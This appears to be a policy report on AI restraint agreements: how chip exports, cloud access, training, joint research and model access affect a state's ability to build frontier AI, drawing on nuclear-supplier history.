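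A state may get a capable model sooner if it waits for better algorithms before it starts training. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the operations needed for a given capability fall by two-thirds each year. With 10,000 H200s and today's methods, a state that began now would need four years to train a model as capable as Grok 4. If the trend continued and the state waited 16 months, then used the best methods available, training would take 11 months. It would have the model after 27 months, provided it could learn the new methods.

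Matching the frontier is much harder. If the leading developers triple the size of their largest training runs each year, then after two years a frontier run would take 4.5 × 10²⁷ operations, and 10,000 H200s would need about 36 years to complete it. At the two-year mark, the same chips could produce a model as capable as Grok 4 in about five months.

A restraint agreement affects which of these comparisons matters. A recipient with old chips falls further behind the frontier every year if the provider keeps developing frontier AI. But if all the leading developers stop, the frontier stays where it is, and every improvement in algorithms brings the recipient's old chips closer to it. Hardware left in place would therefore remain a concern for longest under the most comprehensive agreements.

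### What the United States supplies now

American policy includes examples of several of these forms, but none of it rewards states for restraint. It is trade and alliance policy, meant to win customers and strengthen friendly countries while limiting what rivals can get.

In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program, which promotes packages of American chips, cloud services, models and applications to foreign buyers. Dennis and colleagues note that Trump administration officials had presented wider access to American AI as a way to counter rivals' influence in emerging markets. The State Department has also organised Pax Silica, a coalition to secure AI supply chains. Fifteen countries had signed its declaration by June 2026.

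The largest foreign project is a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, announced in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1 of new* (2025). G42, an Emirati company, is building the first gigawatt with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. If each chip drew 2 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and networking, the first 200 megawatts would run 100,000 chips. Even if they were no faster than H200s, those chips could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in 145 days. On the same assumption about power, the full campus could run 2.5 million chips.

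This project doesn't fit neatly into either of the first two rows of the table, because an Emirati company is building the site with foreign partners. The UAE also hasn't given up frontier AI in return. Dennis and colleagues list it, with France and Canada, among the countries whose companies are pursuing frontier capabilities.

War has since complicated the plan. Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026, and an Iranian military video named the new campus as a target in April. The National describes a redesign that would spread the campus over smaller sites and add underground facilities and air defences. Spreading out the chips would make them less useful for large training runs, which work best when chips are close together. But the defences would make it harder for anyone, including the United States, to destroy the data centres if the host government seized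 them. The first 200 megawatts were nearly finished by October, according to El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*, although The National said it was unclear how far construction had progressed.

The rules on who may receive chips have changed repeatedly. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have introduced tiered export licensing for advanced chips worldwide and controls on some model weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. On 19 November 2026 it formally rescinded most of the rule and introduced a narrower one on remote access (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC*, 2026).

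The new rule addresses a gap in the earlier controls. Companies based in China could not buy the most advanced American chips, but it appeared that they could legally rent them abroad. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips And Formally Rescinds* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls, had advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity as a service. The agency now maintains that its rules have prohibited such rentals since 2023.

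Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will give companies from China or other arms-embargoed countries more computing power than a set limit, equivalent to about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Training Grok 4 on that many chips would take about 53 years. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that share work, so a company might rent less than the limit at each of several unconnected data centres, but it would struggle to combine them for one large training run.

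The rule also depends on who owns the chips. Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, but qualifying companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipment. A qualifying American company can therefore put chips in a Malaysian data centre more easily than a Malaysian company can.

The United States has less power over chips already abroad. Morrison Foerster notes that data centres already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat works best on data centres that still need more chips, although other penalties may deter the rest.

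### The H200 sales to China

In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200s to approved customers in China, reversing a policy of denying such exports. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in* (2026) lists the terms. Shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity shipped to American customers for domestic use, independent laboratories in the United States had to test the chips, and the government charged a 25% tariff when they passed through the country. The terms also included checks on buyers but did not bar them from building frontier models.

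The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) revealed that companies had asked to send 3.4 million chips to China and that the Commerce Department had approved more than 879,000. These were H200s and a comparable AMD chip. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) lists allocations including 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. With 150,000 H200s, a company could complete Grok 4's training run in a little over three months.

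Far fewer chips reached the buyers. In July a Commerce Department official told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. Several large Chinese internet companies later received about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 remained in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to Reuters reporting in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China, Raising Questions Over*. A company with 10,000 chips would need the four years calculated above. The 600,000 in Hong Kong could complete the same run in 24 days if they were combined into a single cluster that ran equally well. Building such a cluster would be very difficult.

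Nvidia announced on 17 November 2026 that it had stopped shipping these chips to China. It did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, the most prominent advocate of the sales, had just resigned. Orton (2026), in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*, reports that the board brought him back on 23 November.

### Does selling chips create dependence or speed up the buyer?

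Huang and his allies argue that sales keep buyers dependent on American technology. If American companies leave the Chinese market, they say, Chinese chipmakers get the customers and the revenue to improve their products. Huang called giving up that market "a disservice to our country" in an interview quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk, a former State Department adviser, makes a broader version of the argument for friendly countries in the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026). He writes that a country that builds its digital infrastructure on American chips, cloud platforms and models would face high switching costs for decades.

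Critics reply that the buyer gets the benefit immediately. *Sharper* (2025), a collection from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, includes the commentary "America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China", which argues that outright sales reduce the American lead in AI for little benefit. A supplier that rents out chips can also stop the service.

Beijing's behaviour gives the sellers some support. It restricted H200 imports to reduce the country's dependence on American technology, even though Chinese companies were short of computing power. It evidently thought American chips would create dependence, take business from Chinese chipmakers, or both. But the strategy is limited because a government that fears dependence can refuse the chips. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, says China had largely done so before Nvidia stopped shipping them,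 according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

The requests for 3.4 million chips support the critics, since they suggest that Chinese companies expected large gains from American hardware. But they don't show how many of the chips would have been used to train frontier models rather than run existing ones for customers. Too few chips were delivered to measure how much the sales sped up Chinese AI. A fair test of the sellers' claim would compare Chinese chipmaking with and without American competition, but the policy changed too often in 2025 and 2026 to allow that comparison.

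The commercial cost of refusing to sell is also uncertain. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rules might reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, expected no effect on total revenue because other customers were waiting for chips. If she is right, the United States loses few sales in the short term by refusing Chinese customers, and the commercial argument for selling depends mainly on what those customers will buy years from now.

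Renting chips carries less hardware risk than selling them, but the customer still keeps any model it has trained, and rental companies may pass chips on illegally. American authorities spent more than two years investigating whether Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had diverted chips to China, and put it on a trade blacklist in November 2026, according to Head Topics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO as Open-Weight AI and Chip Export Rules*. By then the United States had placed new limits on renting to Chinese companies and created a procedure for approving H200 sales to them, nearly the reverse of what the critics recommended.

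Sellers and critics may both be right, but about different periods. Chips speed up a buyer's work as soon as it installs them, while dependence gives the supplier leverage only when the buyer needs replacements, repairs or more capacity. Chips therefore provide less leverage than the nuclear fuel the United States used to pressure Taiwan in the 1970s, because a data centre can keep working for years without another delivery, while a power station stops when its fuel runs out.

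A recipient with 100,000 H200s could finish a training run like Grok 4's in 145 days, before a ban on new chips did it much harm. With 10,000 chips, the run would take years, long enough for the ban to harm it. Even the larger owner may hold back if its banks, hospitals and ministries use the same chips every day, because the government would have to interrupt those services to free the chips for training.

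## What do training, joint research and model access leave behind?

A provider can stop shipping chips or close a cloud account, but it cannot take back what people have learned. The recipient also keeps any research results it has seen and any text or code a foreign model has produced for it. The provider therefore has to judge how much a benefit will add to the recipient's capabilities before granting it.

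Engineers still need compute, but their skills usually outlast a generation of chips.

### Which skills are scarce

General AI education teaches people how models work, how to program them and how to read the research. It is easy to find, since universities in many countries offer it and much of the material is free online. In the three years to June 2019, American universities awarded about 6,550 doctorates in computing and mathematics to students on temporary visas, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *U.S. stay rates for S&E doctorates holding temporary U.S. visas* (2026).

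A large training run also takes practice. Thousands of chips have to work together for weeks or months. Some chips fail, and training can become unstable, so engineers must decide whether to continue or go back to an earlier saved version of the model. Much of what they know is tacit knowledge, which people pick up by doing the work and find hard to write down.

Practice is scarce because it is expensive. Renting 10,000 chips for a month at $2 an hour each costs about $14 million, and a new team would probably need several attempts. Cloud credits meant for research can therefore also pay for this practice.

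The Chinese developer DeepSeek shows how much work may lie behind one successful training run. It put the cost of training its V3 model at about $6 million and reported that it never had to go back to an earlier version. Zegart and Johnston (2025) note in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* that the $6 million covered only the final run, and that experts put the true cost of compute closer to half a billion dollars. If they are right, the final run accounted for about 1% of the total. A state can learn how the final run worked by reading DeepSeek's paper, but it doesn't gain the experience DeepSeek built up beforehand.

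Knowledge of a leading laboratory's methods is scarcer still. Developers seldom publish which data they chose, which experiments failed or how they set up reinforcement learning. An engineer who knows these things can save a new team months of work without copying any files. But this knowledge may soon become less useful as laboratories change their methods and rivals publish similar ones. Experience running large clusters probably stays useful for longer.

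A recipient would not need many such people. DeepSeek credited about 150 people with research and engineering on V3. Placing twenty engineers in the team that trains a leading laboratory's models may help a breakout more than sending a thousand students to ordinary master's courses.

### Where DeepSeek's researchers trained

Zegart and Johnston traced the careers of the 223 people who wrote DeepSeek's first five papers, using OpenAlex, a catalogue of research that records authors' institutions. Of the 201 authors with known affiliations, 111 (55%) had only ever belonged to Chinese institutions. Just 49 (24%) had ever belonged to an American one, 31 of them for a single year.

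American training therefore can't account for most of DeepSeek's staff. It may still have mattered more than these figures suggest, because other researchers cited the 49 about twice as often, on average, as DeepSeek's authors overall. DeepSeek also had a core of 31 people who worked on all five papers. Half of the 28 with known affiliations had spent time outside China, eight of them in the United States.

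Some of the matches between authors and institutions look doubtful. The list of American institutions includes the copyright organisation Creative Commons, several hospitals and ORCID, which issues identification numbers to researchers. Two authors appear only as "B. Zhang" and "Y. Q. Wang", names that many scientists share. If the catalogue merged different people's records, it would credit some authors with American affiliations they never had and with other people's citations. Both the 24% and the higher citation counts could then be inflated.

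In June 2026 the Hoover Institution, the Stanford research centre that published the study, released an update covering seven papers and 356 authors. The share with only Chinese affiliations had barely changed, at 53.5%. Most of those who had trained in the United States were back in China, and those who had spent longer in America were no more likely to remain there. The update concludes that American institutions train researchers who then leave.

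The data can't show how often Chinese researchers return home after training in the United States, because everyone in the study had worked on a paper for a Chinese company. If 1,000 trained in the United States and 900 stayed, the other 100 could still fill many of the posts at a company like DeepSeek. A study of that company would find that nearly all its American-trained staff had gone home. To find out how many people return, a study would have to start with everyone who trained abroad.

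### Who goes home

Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, tracked 100 researchers of Chinese origin who were working at American institutions in 2019 and had a paper accepted that year at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. By 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere.

Earlier evidence is consistent with this. The New York Times' *A U.S. Secret Weapon in A.I* cites a Georgetown University study finding that, through 2018, nine in ten Chinese nationals who completed AI doctorates in the United States stayed for at least five years. In computing and mathematics, 75% of foreign doctoral graduates from all countries were still in the United States about five years after graduating, as were 76% of an earlier group after about ten years.

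Emigration can turn training into a loss for the recipient. Suppose a provider pays for 100 students from one country to take doctorates abroad, and 75 stay there. If 40 of the 100 would otherwise have become AI researchers at home, the country ends up with 25 researchers instead of 40. The 25 who return may be better trained, but the country's capacity could still fall. Yugoslavia's nuclear institutes lost many of their best scientists in a similar way.

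How many students return home depends on where they come from. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics reports five-year stay rates for all science and engineering doctorates that range from 97% for Iranians to 50% for South Koreans, with Chinese graduates at 83%. At those rates, about three of every hundred Iranian scholarship students would go home, compared with fifty of every hundred South Koreans. Iran's figure may partly reflect conditions there, so a change of government or an economic recovery could bring more people back.

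Even if few people return to China, they may have a large effect on Chinese AI. Yang Zhilin, one of the ten people in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample who moved to China, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University. In 2023 he founded Moonshot AI, which has raised more than $1 billion and makes the Kimi models, among the best that anyone can download. Two others took leading roles in AI at large technology companies, and five became professors at top Chinese universities.

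Flows of researchers can also change with politics. Across all the sciences, the number of researchers returning to China each year rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022, according to research described in Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US*. But the share of Chinese doctoral graduates who said they intended to stay in the United States fell only temporarily during the pandemic, from 79.4% in 2018 to 73.8% in 2021, and was back to 79.3% in 2024, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Research doctorate recipients with temporary visas intending to stay* (2025).

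Sheehan and Zhuang write that Chinese researchers in the United States have faced pressures including visa delays, travel restrictions and criminal cases that later collapsed. A provider that responded to a breach by cancelling the visas of the recipient's students and engineers would create similar pressure and send home the people whose skills the recipient needed most.

Sheehan and Zhuang think China is now losing fewer researchers. In 2019, Chinese institutions employed 11% of the researchers in the NeurIPS sample. By 2022 their share was 28%, compared with 42% for American institutions, and nearly half of the authors were of Chinese origin. Foreign training explains less about a country's AI capacity as its own universities improve. But China has a far larger pool of students than most states that might join a restraint agreement, so a small state would probably depend on foreign training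 for longer.

### Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing

A provider can also bring the training to the recipient. In 1998 Microsoft opened a basic research laboratory in Beijing, now called Microsoft Research Asia. According to *The Whampoa Academy of China's Internet* (Wang, 2016), Bill Gates promised $80 million for a laboratory of about 100 people and hired the speech-recognition researcher Kai-Fu Lee to run it. Chinese scholars then published fewer than 15 papers a year at the conferences of the leading international computing society, less than 0.5% of the total.

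Lee first recruited Chinese scientists who had settled abroad. Zhang Yaqin agreed to return after 13 years away, and his decision persuaded others. Nearly 20 had returned by the laboratory's first anniversary. They trained new graduates from Chinese universities, many of whom later took their skills to Chinese companies. By 2016 more than 500 former staff were working at large Chinese technology firms and more than 100 were teaching at leading universities. These totals come from a celebrity magazine that doesn't explain how it counted, but the former staff it names include the presidents of Baidu and Xiaomi and the founder of Alibaba's cloud business.

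Even a short stay at the laboratory could matter. Yin Qi worked on facial recognition there as a student intern, and in October 2011 he founded Megvii, which became one of China's best-known AI companies, according to KrASIA's *From classmates to co-founders*. More than twenty years after the laboratory opened, people who had worked at Microsoft were starting companies to build large language models. One was Zhou Ming, a former deputy head of the laboratory, who founded Lanzhou Technology in 2021, according to Pandaily's *Microsoft Global Partner Jiang Daxin Starts A Large-scale Modeling Business*. This long delay resembles the one between nuclear help and the military use of that help.

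The laboratory also published its work, which spread the benefits beyond China. Four of its researchers wrote the 2015 paper on ResNet, a design that made it much easier to train neural networks with many layers. Anyone could read the paper, but the researchers' own skills went to the few employers that could hire them. MacroPolo (2019), a research group at the Paulson Institute, followed their later careers. Shaoqing Ren founded Momenta, a self-driving car company in Beijing, with two other alumni of the laboratory, while others joined companies in China and the United States.

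It is hard to know how much of this would have happened without Microsoft. Zhang Hongjiang, one of the first scientists to return, told Wang's magazine that his group could not have achieved so much without China's rapid growth. Chinese technology companies would have needed researchers anyway. Even so, Microsoft has quoted one of its managers calling the alumni network one of the company's greatest contributions to Chinese research and development.

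The Hoover study found that most DeepSeek researchers had only Chinese affiliations. By that measure, a student in Beijing whose professor came from Microsoft Research Asia would count as entirely home-trained. The study can therefore show that China no longer has to send most of its researchers abroad, but not how much their teachers owed to foreign institutions.

Most Chinese doctoral students in the United States stayed there, whereas the Beijing laboratory gave established scientists a reason to return and younger ones a place to learn. A provider worried about the capacity a recipient retains might therefore prefer to offer scholarships abroad, but a recipient that wants to keep its talent would prefer a laboratory at home.

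An employer can later move some of its staff out of the country. Semafor reported that in 2024 Microsoft offered 700 to 800 staff in China, mostly engineers working on cloud computing and machine learning, the chance to move to countries such as the United States, Ireland and Australia. They could refuse, and the offer didn't cover the hundreds of people who had already left Microsoft for Chinese companies.

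### Joint research by subject

Joint research combines training with access to new results, so its risk depends heavily on the subject. The table gives a rough judgement for each subject.

| Subject | What the recipient learns | Help towards a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | How to control a model and detect dangerous behaviour | Mostly indirect |
| Evaluation | How to measure what a model can do | Small, unless the tests become training tasks |
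| Applications | How to adapt a finished model to medicine, farming or a local language | Small, though it gives practice in later stages of training |
| Training methods | How to make large runs succeed | Direct |
| Efficiency | How to reach the same capability with less computation | Direct |

Efficiency research can substitute for chips. DeepSeek reported that its V2 model, released in May 2024, outperformed its predecessor and cost 42.5% less to train. A state that learned to save that much computation could do with 100 chips what had previously taken 174. In the previous section's example, 10,000 H200s needed four years to train a model as capable as Grok 4. The same saving would cut that to about two years and four months. A provider that limited chip exports but helped with efficiency would partly undo its own limit.

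DeepSeek published its efficiency methods, so a recipient can already learn them for free. Joint work on efficiency adds to the recipient's capacity only if the provider contributes unpublished methods or experts who can make the published ones work.

Safety research can also produce general training methods. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training a system with human judgements about which of two results is better. They were working on a safety problem, how to teach machines goals that are hard to write down. Developers later used the same method to turn language models into helpful chatbots. Joint research on making models obey instructions could likewise make a recipient's own models more useful.

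Joint work on evaluation can also help the recipient train more capable models. Suppose two states write 1,000 difficult programming problems, with software that marks the answers, to find out when a model becomes dangerous at hacking. A developer can use the same problems and software to train a model by reinforcement learning. The provider could reduce this risk by sharing only the scores and the general method. But the recipient would then have to trust tests it couldn't inspect, which would weaken one of the reasons for doing the research together.

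Applications are usually safer because the work starts from a finished model. Teaching a model to answer farmers' questions in Swahili may need only a small cluster and a few thousand good examples. The engineers would still learn to prepare data, adjust a model's weights and check the results. Those skills help in the later stages of building a frontier model, but they don't prepare anyone to keep 100,000 chips working together.

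A project on one subject can also build skills in another. A study of why large models behave badly may require people to train several large models, which gives the team practice in training them. The experiments a project requires are therefore a better guide to its risk than the subject on the grant application.

### Learning from a stronger model's answers

Access to a finished model can add to a state's capacity, even though it looks safer than joint research. The state can use the model's answers to train its own, or use the model for AI research.

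In distillation, a developer gives a stronger model many questions, collects its answers and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. The weaker model gains some of the stronger one's ability without going through the same training. Developers do this openly with their own models. In January 2025 DeepSeek released six small models distilled from its R1 reasoning model, starting from the freely available Qwen and Llama models.

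Distillation becomes contentious when a developer uses a competitor's model without permission. In February 2026 the American company Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that they had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, breaking the company's terms of service and regional access rules.

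Anthropic itself calls distillation a widely used and legitimate training method, and Lichtenberg (2026), in Fortune, places the accusation in a long debate over the line between fraud and standard industry practice. The figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. Even if the figures are exact, the number of exchanges doesn't show how much the Chinese models improved as a result.

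If the average answer was 1,000 tokens long, 16 million exchanges would yield 16 billion tokens, about a thousandth of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used to train V3. That is too little to replace the early stage of training, in which a model learns language and general knowledge from huge amounts of text, but it could help in the later stages, when a developer teaches a model to reason, write code or use software.

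A state could skip the early stage by downloading a free model. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (one of the numbers that make up a model's weights) for each token. For a model with 70 billion parameters, 16 billion tokens would therefore require

6 × 7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.6 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 6.7 × 10²¹ operations

A hundred H200s at 40% utilisation could do this distillation in about two days. Training Grok 4 took about 75,000 times as many operations. Distillation is therefore feasible for states that could not train a frontier model from scratch.

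Distillation would not normally produce a frontier model, because a small model trained this way usually falls short of its teacher, and further improvement requires other training. It helps a state follow the leaders more closely but not overtake them. That may still be enough to worry a provider if the agreement is meant to stop a dangerous capability from spreading.

The answers also remain after the provider ends access. Sixteen billion tokens of text take up roughly 60 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. The larger the benefit, the harder it may be to notice someone collecting the answers. The reserved capacity in the previous section, meant for a country of 50 million people, produced five million tokens a second, enough to generate 16 billion in less than an hour. Someone who spread the collection over a month would use little more than a thousandth of the country's traffic, so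 the provider would have to look at what users were asking as well as how much.

### Models as research labour

A recipient could also ask a frontier model to write training software, plan experiments or find out why a run failed. The model might replace some of the scarce engineers described above. Leading developers already use their models in this way, and in 2026 they published figures on how much they do so.

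In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June, Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May.

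OpenAI made a comparable claim in September in *Research acceleration*, saying it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the work and choose the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention.

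These are the companies' measures of their own products, and they don't show that AI progress has sped up as a result. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests, has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. From GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, each OpenAI's leading model at the time, the score rose at a similar pace, about 16 points a year. Progress sped up in 2024, but the index shows no clear further acceleration while Anthropic's 26% figure was climbing. Ramez Naam argues in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* that OpenAI's results on real research tasks have been flat.

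More code doesn't necessarily mean more finished work either. In September 2026, MIT Sloan reported that Demirer, Musolff and Yang had found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. An effect on AI research could still appear later, because experiments take time and new models are only now doing a large share of the work.

In an independent test in July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 two research questions from unpublished conference papers (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*). The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to settle much, but they suggest that the agents were better at carrying out research than at judging what counts as a good answer.

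That weakness matters less to a state trying to catch up. A leading laboratory has to decide what to try next, while a state two years behind can follow methods others have already shown to work, so it mostly needs engineering. Models may therefore shorten breakout time even if they do little to speed up progress at the frontier. Nobody has measured this, and the companies' figures are no substitute, because they come from laboratories with experienced staff, huge clusters and private code for the models to build on. A state without those might gain more from a model's help because it lacks engineers, or less because nobody there could tell when the model was wrong.

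If the provider cut off access, the recipient could no longer use the model, but it would keep the software the model had written and whatever its engineers had learned. It could also switch to a free model, with some loss of quality.

### What is already free

A benefit adds only what the recipient could not get elsewhere. Much AI research is public, and several developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) reports that several organisations in both the United States and China work near the edge of AI capabilities. Sheehan and Zhuang note that many American start-ups build on free Chinese models such as Kimi and Qwen, often because these models perform well at a low price.

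The value of access to a closed model depends on how far free models lag behind it. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated the gap at about three months on average. More recent test scores suggest the gap is still substantial. In late September 2026 the research firm Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 on its index of model intelligence, while Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, reported 46 for its open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro. The 12-point difference doesn't translate directly into months. The leading score had been 53 earlier that month, so a single release can change the gap considerably.

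If downloadable models lag the best closed model by three months, access to the closed model gives a recipient about what it could download three months later. Offering access would then do little to shorten breakout time, but threatening to withdraw it would also give the provider little leverage. With a lag of two years, both the danger and the leverage would be much greater.

A restraint agreement would probably change what people can get for free from open-weight models. If the leading developers stopped training more capable models but kept releasing the ones they had, open-weight models could catch up, and access to a closed model would soon add almost nothing. If the agreement also stopped new releases of weights, the gap would remain and access to a closed model would keep its value as an inducement. In either case, people would keep the models they had already downloaded.

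Joint research on safety and applications often produces papers that anyone can read, so its main private benefit is the experience participants gain. General education adds teachers, time and qualifications to material that is largely free. But public material does not include months of practice on a cluster of tens of thousands of chips, or a leading laboratory's record of what failed. A recipient can get those only by working with people who already have them or by making its own mistakes.

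## Can AI suppliers draw the kind of line nuclear suppliers drew after 1974?

If a provider cannot take a benefit back, it has to decide beforehand what to withhold. After India's nuclear test in 1974, suppliers chose to keep selling reactors and fuel but to withhold the plants that make weapons material.

A state with reactors but no enrichment or reprocessing plant can have plenty of electricity and still lack weapons material. A large power reactor produces roughly 200 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for more than twenty bombs, but the state cannot use it without separating it from the used fuel.

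### How the suppliers agreed

The Non-Proliferation Treaty required safeguards on nuclear exports but did nothing to discourage exporters from selling enrichment or reprocessing technology, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014). France, a major exporter, had refused to sign the treaty, so other suppliers could expect to lose sales to French companies if they tightened their terms alone.

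Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, arranged secret talks among seven exporters, including France and the Soviet Union, and these became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. French officials worried that states without a nuclear industry would see the group as a "cartel". France joined after Kissinger promised that the group would decide by consensus, which allowed the most reluctant member to limit the rules. In 1975 the members approved guidelines in which they agreed to show "restraint" in exporting sensitive technology and to require safeguards on a list of nuclear items. The guidelines did not ban sensitive exports and were not binding under international law.

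The Nuclear Suppliers Group did not meet regularly between 1978 and 1991, according to its *What are the NSG Guidelines?*. Its members resumed regular meetings when the Gulf War exposed the extent of Iraq's weapons programme. They then agreed to supply only states that put all their nuclear material under safeguards, though they later made an exception for India.

The IAEA tightened the terms of its own help. Its principles for technical assistance require recipients to accept safeguards on any help in sensitive areas, which include enrichment, reprocessing, making heavy water and handling plutonium. This is weaker than refusing such help.

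Congress went further in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. *Reconsidering US Nuclear Cooperation Agreements* (Nephew, 2020) lists what a customer without nuclear weapons must now accept. It must keep all its nuclear material under IAEA safeguards, including material that did not come from the United States. It needs American consent before it enriches or reprocesses anything it has received. If it ends safeguards or explodes a nuclear device, the United States can demand its material and equipment back. This right of return is meant to reduce the capacity a customer keeps after a breach, but a government that has just tested a bomb is unlikely to dismantle a reactor and return it.

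The 1978 law did not require customers to forgo enrichment using their own technology. In 2004 President George W. Bush sought something closer to that, proposing that the Nuclear Suppliers Group refuse enrichment and reprocessing technology to every state that did not already have it. The other members would not go that far, and in 2011 the group settled on criteria for such exports. One is that the buyer accept either a comparable regional arrangement or the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives IAEA inspectors wider access, including to sites a state has not declared.

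### Why enrichment was a good place for the line, and how it leaked

If suppliers had allowed enrichment and only limited how far a state took it, the limit would have been a weak safeguard, because most of the work comes early. To make one kilogram of 90% enriched uranium from natural uranium, leaving 0.3% uranium-235 in the waste, a plant has to do about 193 units of enrichment work. It has done about 150 of them by the time the uranium reaches 5%, the level used in power stations, and about 177 by the time it reaches 20%. A state that enriches only for its power stations therefore has the machines to make weapons-grade uranium, and a stock of material on which it has already done more than three-quarters of the work.

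Technology gradually weakened the line. In the 1960s officials thought mostly about plutonium and enormous enrichment plants. Centrifuges need less energy and are easier to hide, which Nephew says attracted Pakistan, North Korea and Iran. In 1978 France pulled out of a contract to build Pakistan a reprocessing plant, but Pakistan carried on with centrifuges. George Vest, an American official who had helped set up the suppliers' group, judged that its guidelines closed many loopholes but could not stop a state from developing its own weapons capabilities.

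### The United Arab Emirates

In 2009 the United Arab Emirates signed a nuclear agreement with the United States in which it gave up enrichment and reprocessing. American officials and members of Congress came to call these terms the "gold standard". A South Korean company built the country's reactors, at Barakah, but the reactor design contains a good deal of American technology, and the American firm Westinghouse was a key contractor. The National's *How US conditions on Saudi nuclear accord could torpedo the deal* (2026) points out that the Emirates could therefore hardly have gone ahead without Washington.

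Emirati officials said they accepted the terms partly to get access to the best American technology. They repeated this after the 2015 agreement with Iran, which let Iran go on enriching uranium. They said the prospect of losing that technology was enough to deter them from starting their own enrichment programme. In this case the inducement seems to have worked much as its designers hoped, because the Emirates got electricity and a continuing reason to keep their promise.

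The Emirates' case is weaker evidence than it looks, because the country had no enrichment plant to close and might never have built one anyway. Few other states accepted the same terms. Taiwan did in 2013, but it depends on the United States for its security. Saudi Arabia and Jordan refused, and Vietnam and Mexico said only that they intended to buy fuel on the market.

The Emirates also protected themselves against being the only country to accept restraint. In their agreement, the United States promises them terms no worse than those it gives other countries in the Middle East. If another country gets a better deal, the Emirates may withdraw, according to Nephew's 2020 report, or renegotiate, according to his 2026 article on Saudi Arabia. Either way, an exception for one country could end the Emirates' restraint even if they had kept to the agreement.

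### North Korea

The Agreed Framework of October 1994 was a harder test, because North Korea already had what suppliers wanted to withhold. It had a small reactor at Yongbyon that made plutonium, a plant there to separate it, and two larger reactors under construction. It agreed to freeze and later dismantle them all. In return, it would get two light-water reactors with a combined capacity of about 2,000 megawatts, and 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first was finished. The United States, South Korea and Japan set up a consortium to build the light-water reactors.

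Light-water reactors run on enriched fuel, which North Korea would have had to import. Operators also have to shut them down to take out the fuel, which makes it harder to remove plutonium unnoticed. The parties staggered their obligations. The consortium would hold back the main nuclear components until inspectors had confirmed how much plutonium North Korea had made, and North Korea would finish dismantling its old plants only when the new reactors were complete.

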